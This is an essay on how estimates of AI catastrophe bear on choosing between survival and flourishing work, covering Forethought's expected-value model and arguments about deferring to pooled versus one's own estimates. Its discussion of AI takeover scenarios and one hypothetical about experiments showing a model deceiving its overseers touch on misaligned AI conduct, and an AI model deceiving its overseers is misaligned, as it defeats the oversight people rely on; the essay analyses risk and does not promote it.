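# Acting on one's own estimate of AI catastrophe or on the community's when choosing work

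## How the choice between survival and flourishing work depends on the chance of catastrophe

Work to improve the long-run future can aim at survival or at flourishing. Survival work lowers the chance of an existential catastrophe, an event that fixes the long-run future at almost no value, whether or not humans die out. Flourishing work raises the value of the future if no such catastrophe happens. The case for survival work gets stronger as the chance of catastrophe rises, but informed people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe range from under 1% to over 90%. A researcher picking a career or a funder dividing a budget therefore has to decide whose estimate to use, or find a way to choose without one.

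Survival work includes alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend, and defences against engineered pandemics, such as bunkers, stockpiles of protective equipment and ultraviolet lighting that sterilises indoor air. Flourishing work is newer and more varied. It covers who may claim resources beyond the solar system, what legal rights digital minds should have, which values developers build into advanced AI, and how to stop a small group from using AI to seize power. The two overlap, since a government that handles the arrival of superintelligence more carefully probably improves both the odds of survival and what comes after.

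### A model with two factors

The philosopher William MacAskill and colleagues at the research organisation Forethought compare the two kinds of work in Forethought's *Better Futures*, a series of essays from August 2025. The technical supplement, Forethought's *The Basic Case for Better Futures* (2025), contains the derivation. "Value" there means the difference that intelligent life from Earth makes to the value of the universe. The expected value of the future then splits into two products:

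EV(future) = P(no catastrophe) × EV(future if no catastrophe) + P(catastrophe) × EV(future if catastrophe)

S is the chance that humanity avoids existential catastrophe this century, and F is the expected value of the future if it does, as a share of the best feasible future. The expected value of the future is about S × F, because an existential catastrophe by definition leaves almost no value.

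Forethought defines both terms on a scale where 100% is the value of the best feasible future, meaning the one at the 99.99th centile of a person's own probability distribution over how valuable the future might be. An existential catastrophe is an event before 2100 that essentially guarantees a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero. Catastrophes in later centuries could still wipe out the gains from either kind of work, but Forethought assumes that nobody today can change that later risk. It therefore reduces the value of both options by the same factor and doesn't affect the comparison.

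How large is each problem? Abolishing the risk of catastrophe would raise S to 1 and add F(1−S) to the value of the future. Abolishing the shortfall in flourishing would raise F to 1 and add S(1−F). The relative scale of the two problems is therefore

S(1−F) / F(1−S).

MacAskill's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) compares the two using an 80% chance of survival (S) and a future worth 10% of the best feasible one if we survive (F), numbers close to his own views. Ending the risk of catastrophe would add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10%, a gain of 2% of the best feasible future's value. Ending the shortfall in flourishing would add the missing 90% with 80% probability, a gain of 72%, or 36 times as much. The ratio is the same for small steps. Reducing the risk of catastrophe by a hundredth would gain 0.02%, and reducing the shortfall by a hundredth would gain 0.72%.

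The ratio also equals the odds of survival, S/(1−S), divided by F/(1−F), the equivalent quantity for flourishing. When F is 10%, the ratio is nine times the odds of survival.

| Chance of catastrophe (1−S) | Gain from ending the risk | Gain from ending the shortfall | Relative scale of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 81% | 81 |
| 20% | 2% | 72% | 36 |
| 50% | 5% | 45% | 9 |
| 80% | 8% | 18% | 2.25 |
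| 90% | 9% | 9% | 1 |
| 95% | 9.5% | 4.5% | 0.47 |

The two problems are equally large when S equals F. If F is 10%, that happens at a 90% chance of catastrophe, and if F is 50%, it happens at a 50% chance. Two people who agree on the chance of catastrophe can therefore still disagree about the scale of the two problems. F is an uncertain guess. Forethought considers anything from S = 65% and F = 50%, where the ratio is 1.9, to S = 99% and F = 1%, where it is 9,801, reasonable.

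### What a p(doom) counts

The table requires 1−S, but people usually have a p(doom), their subjective probability of an existential catastrophe from AI. The two may differ because S accounts for catastrophes from every source, including pandemics, and because "doom" has no fixed meaning. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the term generally covers human extinction, permanent disempowerment and the collapse of civilisation, and there is no standard method for calculating p(doom).

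*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) distinguishes extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment. Extinction is the disappearance of every living human. Irreversible collapse is the permanent loss of the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable human civilisation, which could happen with people still alive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity permanently loses any meaningful influence over the direction of civilisation, and it could happen even if people stay alive and prosperous.

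None of the three is a definition in terms of value, which S needs. Suppose AI systems took control and built a civilisation worth 5% of the best feasible future. Humanity would have lost its power permanently, but on Forethought's definition no existential catastrophe would have occurred, and the takeover would count against F instead. In a footnote to *The Basic Case for Better Futures*, Forethought concedes that this can be unintuitive, since some AI takeovers and some human coups fall under S and others under F. It kept the definition because the classic takeover scenario, in which essentially all value disappears, falls under S. Even human extinction need not count fully against S, because Forethought thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually develop a civilisation if *Homo sapiens* alone died out.

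One person's estimate can change a lot with the wording of the question. In April 2023 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who helped pioneer the training of AI from human feedback, put the chance of an AI takeover at 22%, the chance that most humans die within ten years of the arrival of powerful AI at 20%, and the chance that humanity has irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years at 46%. With F at 10%, the 20% figure makes the shortfall in flourishing 36 times as large as the risk of catastrophe, and the 46% figure makes it about 11 times as large. Christiano also warned that he might say 33%, 50% or 66% on different days, and that variation alone moves the ratio between about 18 and 5.

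The effect can be even larger between people. Tremlett's *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests* (2025), an online debate held in March, asked about the extinction of "earth-originating intelligent life". Fin Moorhouse of Forethought put the chance this century at much less than 1%, partly because surviving AI systems would count as intelligent life. Greg Colbourn, a donor and advocate for a global moratorium on advanced AI, did not think that AI successors would count, and gave about 90% on the default trajectory. The two also disagree about AI itself, but part of the gap comes from their different definitions of intelligent life.

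### Where the choice reverses

Where an extra year of work or an extra dollar does the most good depends on each problem's scale, how neglected it is (how little work it already receives), and how tractable it is (how much progress more work would make).

Forethought guesses that flourishing is 10 to 100 times more neglected than survival. Most people badly want not to die. US government agencies value a statistical life at around $10 million, which implies that Americans would pay over $1 trillion to avoid a 0.1-point chance of a catastrophe that killed them all. Forethought does not expect anyone to spend such sums, but takes them as a sign of demand that warnings could awaken. It sees nothing comparable behind the good use of distant resources. (The inference is shaky. Tremlett doubted that a yardstick for small trade-offs between public investments can bear the weight of extinction.)

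Tractability, however, favours work on survival, by a factor of 10 to 100, which is also a guess. A single foundation can pay for alignment research or protective equipment, whereas protecting the rights of digital minds and governing space need regulation, often international, which some of those who benefit from present arrangements will resist. Forethought thinks its case for work on flourishing is most likely to fail on tractability. Its main reason for hope is that work on AI takeover also looked intractable a decade ago, until early research and new organisations gave people something useful to do.

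Forethought concludes that the two factors approximately cancel, so the ratios in the table are a rough guide to priority. By that guide, a person whose own estimate of the chance of catastrophe is 95% should do survival work, since the ratio is 0.47. If the same person adopts a pooled estimate of 20%, the ratio becomes 36 and they should do flourishing work instead, even though their skills and values are the same and they have learned no new fact about AI.

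Flourishing's greater neglectedness and lower tractability would cancel exactly only by coincidence. If flourishing is only 10 times more neglected and 100 times less tractable, every ratio shrinks tenfold and the break-even chance of catastrophe drops from 90% to 47%. If it is 100 times more neglected and only 10 times less tractable, the break-even chance rises to 99%. Replacing one's own estimate with a pooled one changes the choice only if the two lie on opposite sides of the break-even chance, so moving from 5% to 20% makes no difference in any of these cases. Moving from 60% to 15% changes the choice from survival to flourishing at the unfavourable end of Forethought's guesses, where the break-even chance is 47%, but not in the middle, where it is 90%. Deference can also push people towards survival work if their own estimate is low and the pooled one is high.

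How steeply priorities change with the probability depends on a less visible assumption. The table compares equal proportional cuts in the two problems. Forethought's *Is Flourishing Predetermined?* (2026) instead supposes that a unit of effort shifts the log-odds of an outcome (the logarithm of p/(1−p)) by a fixed amount α. The resulting gain in probability is αp(1−p), largest when p is a half and tiny near 0 or 1. If effort has equal power over survival and flourishing, and F stands for the chance of a mostly great future, the value of flourishing work relative to survival work becomes

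S × αF(1−F) / [F × αS(1−S)] = (1−F)/(1−S).

With F at 10%, this gives a ratio of 9 at a 10% chance of catastrophe, 1.8 at 50% and 0.95 at 95%. The break-even point stays at 90%, but the ratio falls only about tenfold between 10% and 95%, compared with more than 170-fold in the table. A person who accepts this version should care less about getting p(doom) exactly right, since a wrong choice loses less value.

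Forethought also corrects for not knowing how hard the problem is. It illustrates the correction with two campaigns for a city bill that has even odds of passing. In one, the council members are undecided. In the other, the mayor has already decided how they will all vote, but the campaigners don't know which way. Lobbying does more in the first. The expected gain from effort is α[p̄(1−p̄) − Var(p)], where p̄ is the average of the probabilities a person thinks possible and Var(p) is their variance. On Forethought's best guesses, the correction cuts the expected gain from flourishing work by about 60% and the gain from survival work by much less, so survival work looks about twice as good relative to flourishing work as it did before. Halving every ratio in the table moves the break-even point from 90% to 82%, while halving the flatter ratios moves it to 45%. Forethought treats a factor of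 two as minor given how much is uncertain, which is reasonable for someone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% but less so for someone who puts it at 60%.

Another correction favours flourishing, because a world that needs rescuing is probably badly run in other respects. Forethought imagines two equally likely states of the world: a well-run one with F at 19% and a 2% risk of catastrophe, and a badly run one with F at 1% and a 38% risk. The overall risk is 20% and the average F is 10%. But if survival work did avert a catastrophe, there is a 95% chance it did so in the badly run world, so the average F of the future it saved is only 1.9%. This makes survival work about a fifth as valuable as it first seemed.

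This correction is small for pessimists. If the average risk is 90%, even the well-run world must face a risk of at least 80%, so an averted catastrophe is little evidence of which world one is in. Even if the badly run world faced certain catastrophe, the expected value of the rescued future would fall only from 10% to 9%. The saved-world argument therefore widens the gap between what optimists and pessimists should do, because it strengthens the case for flourishing work mostly for optimists, and the basic ratio already favored that work for them.

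### When survival is unlikely

MacAskill accepts that his argument depends on the reader's probability of catastrophe. One reader objected that a 90% chance of survival was far too hopeful. MacAskill replied that, because he puts F at 10% or less, flourishing is the larger problem as long as the risk this century is below 90%, but that the argument "gets a lot weaker" as p(doom) rises. When he announced the series, he went further, warning that the argument fails for people with a very high p(doom) and that the essays will interest them less.

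These remarks invite readers to act on their own estimates of the chance of catastrophe, with optimists reading on and pessimists returning to alignment work. Yet the 80% in MacAskill's example rests partly on other people's judgement. He says that many people think survival is likely, and Forethought cites a survey of AI researchers and two collections of forecasts in support. Readers without an estimate will probably adopt one close to the pooled figure, but those who already hold an estimate of 95% can keep it.

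Tyler John, an AI researcher and grantmaker, argued in Tremlett's symposium that whether a pessimist should give up on flourishing work depends on how good the best futures are. If p(doom) is 90% and the best attainable future is 1,000 times better than the default one, preventing extinction would multiply the expected value of the world by 10. John calculated that steering towards the best future would multiply it by 100, so survival work would have to be ten times more tractable to be the better choice. John understated the case for flourishing work by discounting for the 90% risk twice. With a 10% chance of survival (S) and a default future worth 0.1% of the best one (F), the scale of flourishing work is 111 times that of survival work.

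Colbourn called the factor of 1,000 arbitrary, but made a better objection: if catastrophe is both likely and near, efforts to change the direction of civilisation have no time to work. Forethought accepts a version of this point, since it thinks flourishing work looks comparatively better if human-level AI is at least three years away. People who think catastrophe is likely often expect such AI soon, as Colbourn did, so they may have to discount flourishing work for the lack of time as well as for the low chance of survival. John said he spends more of his resources on extinction risk, partly because he doesn't want to die in his thirties.

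A critic writing in March 2026 raised a different objection to pessimists working on flourishing. The critic accepted that even at a 99% chance of extinction, flourishing work could be the better choice if it made the surviving futures more than 100 times better. But flourishing work helps only in worlds that survive, and the critic argued that if survival is unlikely, those worlds are strange ones, to which existing trends and models are poor guides. Terrorists might have destroyed the data centres, an AI-assisted coup might have frozen development, or civilisation might have collapsed and lost most of its knowledge.

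Strange worlds also differ from one another, which makes it hard to find work that helps in most of them. For example, a policy that shifts power from AI companies to governments probably improves the future if humanity survived because governments were unexpectedly wise, but it may have put the wrong people in charge if humanity survived because governments blundered into a nuclear war that halted AI. Whatever great disruption saved the world is also likely to have undone earlier work, including any careful work on today's institutions.

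Assuming survival can even skew a person's ethical views. Suppose someone is unsure whether machines can match human intelligence and whether animals matter as much as humans, and thinks both answers depend on whether humans are special in some deep way. Survival is more likely if machines cannot match us, so assuming it makes human specialness more probable and equal moral weight for animals less probable. In the critic's illustration, credence that animals matter equally falls from 59% to 34%.

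Forethought applies the same discount for tractability, 10 to 100 times, whatever a person's p(doom). If the critic is right, the discount should grow as S falls. A high p(doom) would then make flourishing work less tractable as well as less likely to matter. At an 80% chance of catastrophe, the relative scale is 2.25, so a further loss of a little over half in tractability would be enough to favour survival work.

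The strength of this argument depends on why someone is pessimistic. The critic's own exception is a world where survival depends on the random starting values of one training run. The survivors got lucky in that one respect, and their world is otherwise ordinary. A more realistic exception is a person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 80% because they think alignment is probably very hard but possibly easy. For that person, most surviving worlds are ones where alignment turned out to be easy, and those could look much like the present. The argument is strongest against people who think humanity loses on any ordinary course of events. They would need to say which unusual course they are planning for before they could usefully plan.

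### Own, pooled and all-things-considered estimates

The calculations so far take a probability as given, but a person may have several to choose from. A person's own estimate is the probability they reach from the arguments and evidence before counting what others believe. A pooled estimate is a single probability computed from many people's estimates, such as their median. An all-things-considered estimate is the probability a person holds after counting what others believe, and it usually lies between the other two.

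In June 2024, Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work on neural networks, gave two estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe. His own estimate was over 50%, and his all-things-considered estimate, which allowed for the views of others, was 10–20%. A 2023 survey of AI researchers could supply a pooled estimate. The median answer for the probability that AI leads to human extinction or similarly severe and permanent disempowerment within 100 years was 5%. The mean was 14.4%, so the pooled estimate depends on whether one uses the median or the mean.

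With F at 10%, and ignoring possible differences in definitions, the formula gives a relative scale of 9 for an own estimate of 50%, and less for anything higher. The all-things-considered range gives 36 to 81, the survey's mean about 53 and its median 171. If neglectedness and tractability cancel, flourishing work is the better choice at 50% and at all the lower estimates, so someone with Hinton's numbers might not need to choose between their two estimates. At the end of Forethought's guesses least favourable to flourishing work, every ratio is ten times smaller, so the own estimate gives at most 0.9 and the all-things-considered estimate 3.6 to 8.1. The same person would then favour survival work on their own estimate and flourishing work on their all-things-considered one.

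People who have thought about this choice hold roughly four positions. Some think a person should use the pooled estimate, because many informed people are less likely to be badly wrong than one, and having a view is not evidence of being better than others at forming it. Others think people should use their own estimates, since someone who merely copies the average adds no new information to the field and makes no new bets. A third group would combine recommendations instead of probabilities, by working out what each worldview (a connected set of assumptions that yields both probabilities and advice) recommends and giving each recommendation some weight. A fourth group would start from comparative advantage and what others already do, and choose the work that requires giving up the least value elsewhere. This fits with Forethought's own view, which expects personal fit to often decide careers.

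## The case for deferring to the pooled estimate

A researcher who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 60% may find that their epistemic peers, people as well informed and as good at judging the question, average 10%. An outsider who knew nothing about AI would have no reason to prefer the 60%. Gregory Lewis's *In defence of epistemic modesty* (2017) argues that the researcher has no more reason to prefer it than the outsider does, and that a person's own conviction should count for no more than any one peer's. If 99 peers average 10%, including the researcher's 60% raises the mean only to 10.5%.

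Lewis was writing about belief in general. Most people accept a weak form of the idea. Someone who thinks the bins go out on Thursday, but sees every neighbour's bin on the street on Tuesday, ought to have doubts. The strong form goes much further, giving a person's own view of a question no extra weight just because it is theirs.

### Why an average beats its members

Lewis imagines two peers, Adam and Beatrice, who disagree about whether a tree is an oak. After sharing all their reasons, Adam still gives a probability of 0.8 and Beatrice 0.4. Oliver has no view about the tree but knows that the two are equally reliable. He should say 0.6, because he has no grounds for favouring either, and over thousands of similar disputes this policy would give him a smaller error than always siding with one of them. Adam and Beatrice know as much about their own reliability as Oliver does, and the right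 answer can't depend on which of the two a person happens to be, so they should say 0.6 too.

The Brier score, a common measure of error, shows how much averaging helps. It squares the difference between a probability and the truth (1 if the claim is true, 0 if it is false). If the tree is an oak, Adam's estimate of 0.8 has an error of 0.04 and Beatrice's 0.4 has an error of 0.36. Those errors average 0.20, while the error for their average estimate, 0.6, is only 0.16. If the tree is not an oak, their errors average 0.40 and the error for the average estimate is 0.36. Averaging therefore beats picking one of them at random, whatever the tree is. It does not beat picking the better judge, so Adam should keep his own estimate if he has a reason to think he is the better judge. Most of the dispute over deference is about what could count as such a reason.

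Adam might object that moving to 0.6 throws away what he knows about the leaves. Lewis replies that the 0.8 already includes the leaves, because it summarizes everything Adam considers relevant to the question. If Adam averages and then adjusts the result towards his own reading of the leaves, he counts that reading twice. The researcher makes the same mistake by arriving at 10.5% and then raising it to 30% because the arguments for catastrophe are so convincing, when the 60% was already based on those arguments.

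Averaging more people's guesses reduces the error, but most of the benefit comes from the first ten or so people. If individual guesses scatter around the truth with standard deviation σ, the average of n independent guesses has a typical error of σ/√n. With 10 people the error falls to about a third of one person's, and with 100 to a tenth. The formula assumes that guesses are independent and centred on the truth, as they roughly are when people guess how many sweets are in a jar. Averaging more guesses does not reduce a bias that everyone shares.

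Lewis concedes that a straight average is only an approximation, and gives an example from the computer scientist Hal Finney in which it fails. Two people each see a different one of two tossed coins and estimate the chance that both are heads. Each sees heads and says a half. The average is also a half, but once they hear each other's estimates, both can be certain that both coins are heads, because either would have said zero on seeing tails.

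Estimates of AI risk could combine in the same way. Suppose two researchers both start at 5%, and each finds separate evidence that raises their estimate to 20%. Each body of evidence multiplies the odds by 4.75, so together they raise the odds from 1 to 19 to about 1.19 to 1, a probability of 54%. If both researchers had read the same papers, the right figure would still be 20%. A researcher who could show that the pool's members hold different evidence could justifiably go above their average without claiming to be a better judge than any of them.

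### Disagreement between peers

Lewis draws on a debate among philosophers about how peers should respond to disagreement. Elga (2007), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, defended the equal weight view, on which a person should give a peer's conclusion the same weight as their own. He pictures two friends who judge horse races, consider each other equally good at it, and disagree about who won. If it were reasonable for one of them to be 70% sure of being right each time, then after many disagreements that friend could become almost certain of being the better judge, without ever being able to check a result. Elga thinks this is absurd, whichever friend has in fact judged better.

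David Christensen, a philosopher at Brown University, made a similar point with a restaurant bill. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats his example as the central case for the equal weight view. Two friends with equally good records at mental arithmetic work out each diner's share, and one gets $43 and the other $45. Christensen thinks each should become about equally confident in the two answers. They should not settle on $44, which neither calculation supports. Kelly (2010), a critic of the view, says Elga embraces it outright and Christensen shows considerable sympathy for splitting the difference.

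Kelly objects that two peers who average their estimates may both have misjudged the evidence. In his example, the evidence supports a probability of 0.3, but one person says 0.7 and the other 0.9, and they settle on 0.8. It seems wrong that their agreement should make 0.8 reasonable. Defenders reply that a competent colleague's verdict is evidence even when it misleads, just as a logician may reasonably trust a flawed proof that a capable colleague has checked. Kelly's example is a reason not to treat a pooled figure as the truth, but it is little help to the researcher at 60%, who is as capable of misreading the evidence as the pool and cannot tell from their own perspective which of them has done so.

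Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 90% and someone who puts it at 1% may each find the other's figure absurd, and that gives neither of them an advantage. Elga accepts that a person can sometimes discount an answer for looking absurd, because the equal weight view depends on what the person would have expected beforehand. If one friend works out a share of a modest dinner as $28 and the other gets $280, the first may reasonably suspect the second of a slip, since the first would have said before doing the sum, "If we disagree and my friend's answer looks insane, I am probably right." But if the second friend finds $28 equally insane, and such clashes have gone each way about half the time, neither friend's answer is more likely to be right.

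Elga also holds that if 99 peers have studied a question too, someone's own careful study of it should count for only one part in a hundred, provided the 99 really are peers and reached their conclusions independently. This is the consequence of his view that people find hardest to accept.

In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that under certain conditions two people cannot knowingly disagree. They must have a common prior, meaning they would assign the same probabilities before learning anything. Their rationality must also be common knowledge, meaning each updates correctly on evidence, knows that the other does, knows that the other knows this, and so on. If their probabilities for some event become common knowledge too, those probabilities must be equal. Neither person needs to see the other's evidence, because each can learn from the other's probability.

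The theorem undercuts a common reason for dismissing sceptics about AI risk. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has worked on the problem for decades, thinks an AI catastrophe is far more likely than Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, does. Some people side with Yudkowsky on the grounds that Zuckerberg hasn't studied the arguments. But under Aumann's conditions, Zuckerberg would have moved towards Yudkowsky's view merely on hearing it. His failure to move is evidence against the risk, just as Yudkowsky's concern is evidence for it, and both get stronger the more expert Yudkowsky is.

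Real people do not meet Aumann's conditions. They start from different priors, reason imperfectly and doubt one another's reasoning. When a disagreement persists after both sides know about it, at least part of it must come from these causes, because a disagreement due only to different information would have disappeared. The theorem does not show whose prior is better, so it supports deference only indirectly, by ruling out the comfortable explanation that the other side simply knows less.

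### How a community came by its beliefs

Differences in information still matter, and someone who knows how a group reached its view may be able to tell them apart from differences in priors. An economist proposed a test for this from within effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and includes many people worried about AI. Under this test, an onlooker who knows a community's history should move towards its view if the community started with ordinary beliefs and changed them through costly research, but away from it, towards everyone else's, if the community's beliefs were unusual from the start.

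The economist's example shows how much the history can matter. Half the population starts out giving some claim a probability of 1/3, and the other half gives it 1/2. One woman has researched the claim, and everyone knows her research had a 10% chance of justifying a rise of 1/6 in her estimate, a 10% chance of justifying an equal fall, and an 80% chance of finding nothing useful. She now says 1/2. Outsiders can't tell whether she started at 1/3 and found evidence for the claim or started at 1/2 and found nothing. The second possibility is eight times as likely, so they raise their own estimates by only a ninth of 1/6, from 33% to 35% or from 50% to 52%.

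Someone who knows that she started at 1/3 can add the full 1/6 and reach 50% or 67%, while someone who knows that she started at 1/2 should not move at all. These onlookers end up with different beliefs from the public because they know something about her that the public doesn't, not because they claim to reason better than anyone else. The test is therefore compatible with even a strict form of modesty.

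When the economist applied the test to AI, they gave the community's estimates of existential risk slightly more weight than other people's. Many people in effective altruism were worried about AI before anyone had done much research on it, which suggests unusual priors. Selection explains part of the later concern, since newcomers who found the idea plausible stayed and those who found it crazy left. Still, the economist thought research accounted for slightly more of the concern than sceptical outsiders would guess. They gave much more weight to the community's forecasts of explosive economic growth from AI, because many of the forecasters had started with ordinary expectations and changed their minds through research. They gave the community's favourable view of polyamory less weight than outsiders' views, because it seemed to reflect the personalities the movement attracts.

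The test works better on individuals than on a whole movement. A person whose estimate rose from 1% to 30% over years of study gives the researcher better evidence than one who joined the field already believing the risk was 60%. High estimates are weak evidence if they come mostly from people who held them before joining.

An onlooker who relies on the test must also explain why outsiders have not adopted the community's view. The main reports on explosive growth are public, and investors would profit from knowing whether they are right. If a few weeks' reading would justify a large change of mind, we would expect more investors to have done it. The economist suggested possible explanations, for example that the reports would not change how most people invest, and noted that the gap in beliefs had already narrowed. If no such explanation is plausible, the gap probably reflects different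 priors, and the test is no reason to favour the community's side.

### Who belongs in the pool

Deferring to experts requires using one's own judgement to choose them, as Lewis grants. He compares this to relying on scientific instruments, which people first had to build and check with their unaided senses but can now trust beyond what their senses show. The choice of experts can still be hard. In the early 1940s, explosives experts would probably have denied that a bomb could be many orders of magnitude more powerful than existing ones, while the physicists of the Manhattan Project would have said it could. An outsider had to decide whether the question belonged to explosives or to physics.

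Lewis's other hard case is the philosophy of religion. Most philosophers are atheists, but most philosophers of religion, who know the arguments about God best, are theists. Lewis discounts their support for theism because people who already believe are more likely to take up the subject. Similarly, people who study AI catastrophe for a living tend to have chosen the work because they took the danger seriously. Whoever computes a pooled figure has to decide how much weight to add for their expertise and how much to subtract for this selection.

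A pessimist about AI may be tempted to use Elga's version of the equal weight view to avoid deferring to the pooled estimate. Elga imagines Ann and Beth, who disagree about abortion and also about souls, rights and the treatment of dying infants. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions. Even setting aside her own reasoning about abortion, Ann would not expect Beth to be right about it, so Beth is not her peer on the subject and Ann need not split the difference. Elga uses the case to explain why the equal weight view does not force people to suspend judgement on everything controversial.

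The researcher whose estimate is 60% could reason in the same way. Sceptics may also disagree with the researcher about how fast AI will improve and whether trained systems will pursue goals of their own, and the researcher will think they are wrong about those things too. But if the researcher excludes everyone who disagrees on related questions, the pool will contain only people with similar estimates. Optimists can do the same, and each camp will then defer only to people who already agree with it.

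Under Lewis's stricter test, anyone who wants to discount the experts must answer the question "How are you better?" Showing that experts have a poor forecasting record is not enough unless one's own is better, nor is pointing to a bias that one might share. Even if a bias affects only the experts, they may still be ahead overall because they know so much more. And if one group of experts turns out to be worthless, another may still be better placed than oneself. This test is more useful than Elga's for someone choosing a career, because it requires evidence of better judgement other than the disputed opinions themselves.

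The case for deferring to the pooled estimate does not extend to deferring only to one's own group. In *Against Radical Epistemic Environmentalism*, Simpson and Handfield (2025) dispute the philosopher Neil Levy's claim that it is rational to defer, more or less without question, to the authorities one's own group recognises. They point out that nineteenth-century explorers who ignored indigenous people's life-saving knowledge of diet were also deferring, but only to their own side. A researcher who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 60%, or at 1%, because everyone in the office does is making the same mistake.

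Simpson and Handfield also argue that novices can judge experts to some extent. They describe a member of a doomsday cult whose leader predicts the date the world will end and, when it passes, gives a clever explanation for a new date. The follower may be unable to check the leader's astronomy but can still notice that something is wrong. Such judgments are fallible, but they are easier to make than an estimate of the chance of an AI catastrophe. The need to choose experts therefore limits how precisely anyone can follow Lewis's rule, but it doesn't justify the researcher in going back to 60%.

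As a compromise for difficult cases, Lewis suggests working out for oneself which considerations matter and how they connect, but taking the probabilities from others. Some astronomers once dismissed space travel as infeasible. They agreed with early rocket scientists about the acceleration it needed, but weren't experts on whether a rocket could achieve it. An AI researcher could apply Lewis's approach by breaking the path to catastrophe into steps, then asking machine-learning researchers how capable systems will become and security specialists how well people could contain them. The resulting estimate may differ from 10%, because few people in the original pool will have broken the problem down the same way.

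### When the consensus is out of date

A person who waits for the consensus to shift will react late to new evidence, and there is little time for delay with AI. Lewis acknowledges this drawback and mentions how much harm came from people being slow to recognise the horror of slavery. He replies that modesty also protects people from mistaken enthusiasms, which he says are more common than neglected truths. He offers no count to support this, and even if he is right, neglecting a single truth about extinction could do more harm than many false alarms.

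Elga's treatment of advisers contains a better answer, because it shows that deferring does not require waiting. He imagines trusting a weather forecaster completely while secretly seeding the clouds. The forecaster, unaware of this, gives a 5% chance of rain. The right response is to believe what she would believe if she knew about the seeding. In symbols,

P(H | adviser has P′) = P′(H | X),

where P is one's own probability, H is the claim, P′ is the adviser's probability function and X is whatever one knows that the adviser doesn't.

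Lewis gives the same advice about private evidence. If the researcher has unpublished experiments showing that a model deceives its overseers, and expects the results to move the pooled estimate from 10% to 15%, the researcher should act on 15% now. People tend to overrate their own discoveries, so Lewis would lower the forecast a little towards the old consensus. The researcher can also publish the results and see how far opinion moves. If it hardly moves, the evidence was probably weaker than the researcher thought.

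None of this helps someone whose 60% estimate rests on well-known arguments. Lewis compares such people to a student who learns in an introductory economics class that minimum wages destroy jobs, and concludes that the many economists who support them must have overlooked this. The economists know the argument, and presumably something else the student doesn't. Likewise, people who have read the standard case for AI catastrophe and estimate 10% have already taken that case into account.

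In a footnote, Lewis suggests that for large and irreversible decisions, such as career choice, it may be better to wait a while after one's beliefs favour a change. An alignment researcher with years of specialised training would then not leave the field as soon as a new survey produced a lower estimate of the risk. A funder who can redirect next year's grants has less reason to wait.

### Whether modesty undermines itself

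Lewis finds that most epistemologists, and most of his more intelligent friends, do not hold strong modesty, so a modest person apparently ought to defer to them and stop being modest. He offers some incomplete defences. The critics may mean only that people are entitled to keep their own views, without denying that those who compromise are more accurate. Many other theories also have problems when applied to themselves. If these replies fail, Lewis would exempt modesty from its own rule, which he admits is inelegant. Elga proposed a similar exemption in 2010, and other philosophers have called it arbitrary.

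Even if the objection succeeded, it would show only that people can't reasonably believe in modesty while so many experts reject it, not that modesty is false. Much weaker principles can face the same problem. Christensen gives the example of a person who thinks about a question for ten minutes, then learns that 1,000 better-informed people have independently reached the opposite conclusion after long study. Nearly everyone agrees that this person should defer to them. But 1,000 experts could also come to reject that principle, and its believers would then have to abandon it by its own standard.

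In *Thoroughly Modest Believing*, Christensen (2026) gives a newer answer that needs no exemption. He imagines a student who is 95% confident of her solution to a philosophical puzzle, learns that only a little over 70% of specialists agree with it, and drops to 75%. More senior students then convince her that rational people ignore evidence of their own fallibility, which would make her 75% irrational. Christensen thinks she should keep it anyway. She can doubt that modesty is the correct theory of rational belief and still form her beliefs as it recommends.

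Christensen and others had previously explained such cases by saying that the student expects 75% to be more accurate than 95%, regardless of which is more rational. Christensen now thinks this explanation fails in general, because it depends on how she measures accuracy. Suppose she measures error by distance from the truth rather than by squared distance. She thinks the claim is 75% likely, so the expected error is 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.375 if she says 75%, and 0.75 × 0.05 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 0.275 if she says 95%. On this measure she should expect the immodest answer, 95%, to be more accurate.

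The same trick works on Lewis's oak tree example. If the tree is an oak and error is measured by plain distance, Adam's error is 0.2 and Beatrice's is 0.6. Splitting the difference gives a probability of 0.6, whose error of 0.4 is exactly the average of theirs, so the gain from doing so disappears. Few people would want to measure accuracy this way, since someone who knows that a coin lands heads 60% of the time would score better on average by reporting 100% than by reporting 60%. But the example shows that the accuracy argument relies on a choice of measure that a modest person might also have to doubt.

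Christensen argues that people can have reason to be modest about their conclusions without a theory of rationality or accuracy to explain why. Suppose people short of oxygen feel clear-headed but get a certain kind of calculation right only a sixth of the time. Someone who learns that they were short of oxygen when they did such a calculation should be about one-sixth confident in their answer. The researcher's position is similar. Informed people who have considered the same arguments about AI disagree so widely that many of them must be badly wrong, and the researcher may be one of them. That is a reason to hold the 60% estimate less firmly, even for someone who has never heard of the equal weight view. The case for settling on 10% still depends on the argument from symmetry.

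### Choosing work at 60% when the pool says 10%

People who defer in practice are often less systematic than Lewis. A staff member of 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice to people who want to do good, said they defer "at a discount" to people who know a lot about AI and have high estimates. The staff member finds these people's arguments fairly persuasive and arrives at a lower but still middling probability, then lowers it to about 5% because of worries about the social environment in which they formed their views.

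This procedure doesn't determine how large the discount should be. Another participant suspected that 5% often just means "can't rule it out", and asked why the answer should be 1 in 20 rather than 1 in 1,000. The staff member also noted that people who expect a discount have a perverse incentive to quote more extreme figures. The economist's test would at least base the discount on how much of each high estimate came from research and how much was there from the start.

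Under Lewis's rule, a researcher whose own estimate is 60% should act on the pooled 10.5% but keep reporting 60% in surveys, so that others who average the replies do not count the pool's opinion twice. Whether this changes the choice of work depends on how good a surviving future would be (F). If neglectedness and tractability cancel out, an F of 10% puts the break-even chance of catastrophe at 90%, and the researcher should choose flourishing work on either estimate. With F at 50%, the break-even chance is also 50%, so the researcher's own estimate favours survival work, while the pooled estimate favours flourishing work by a factor of about nine.

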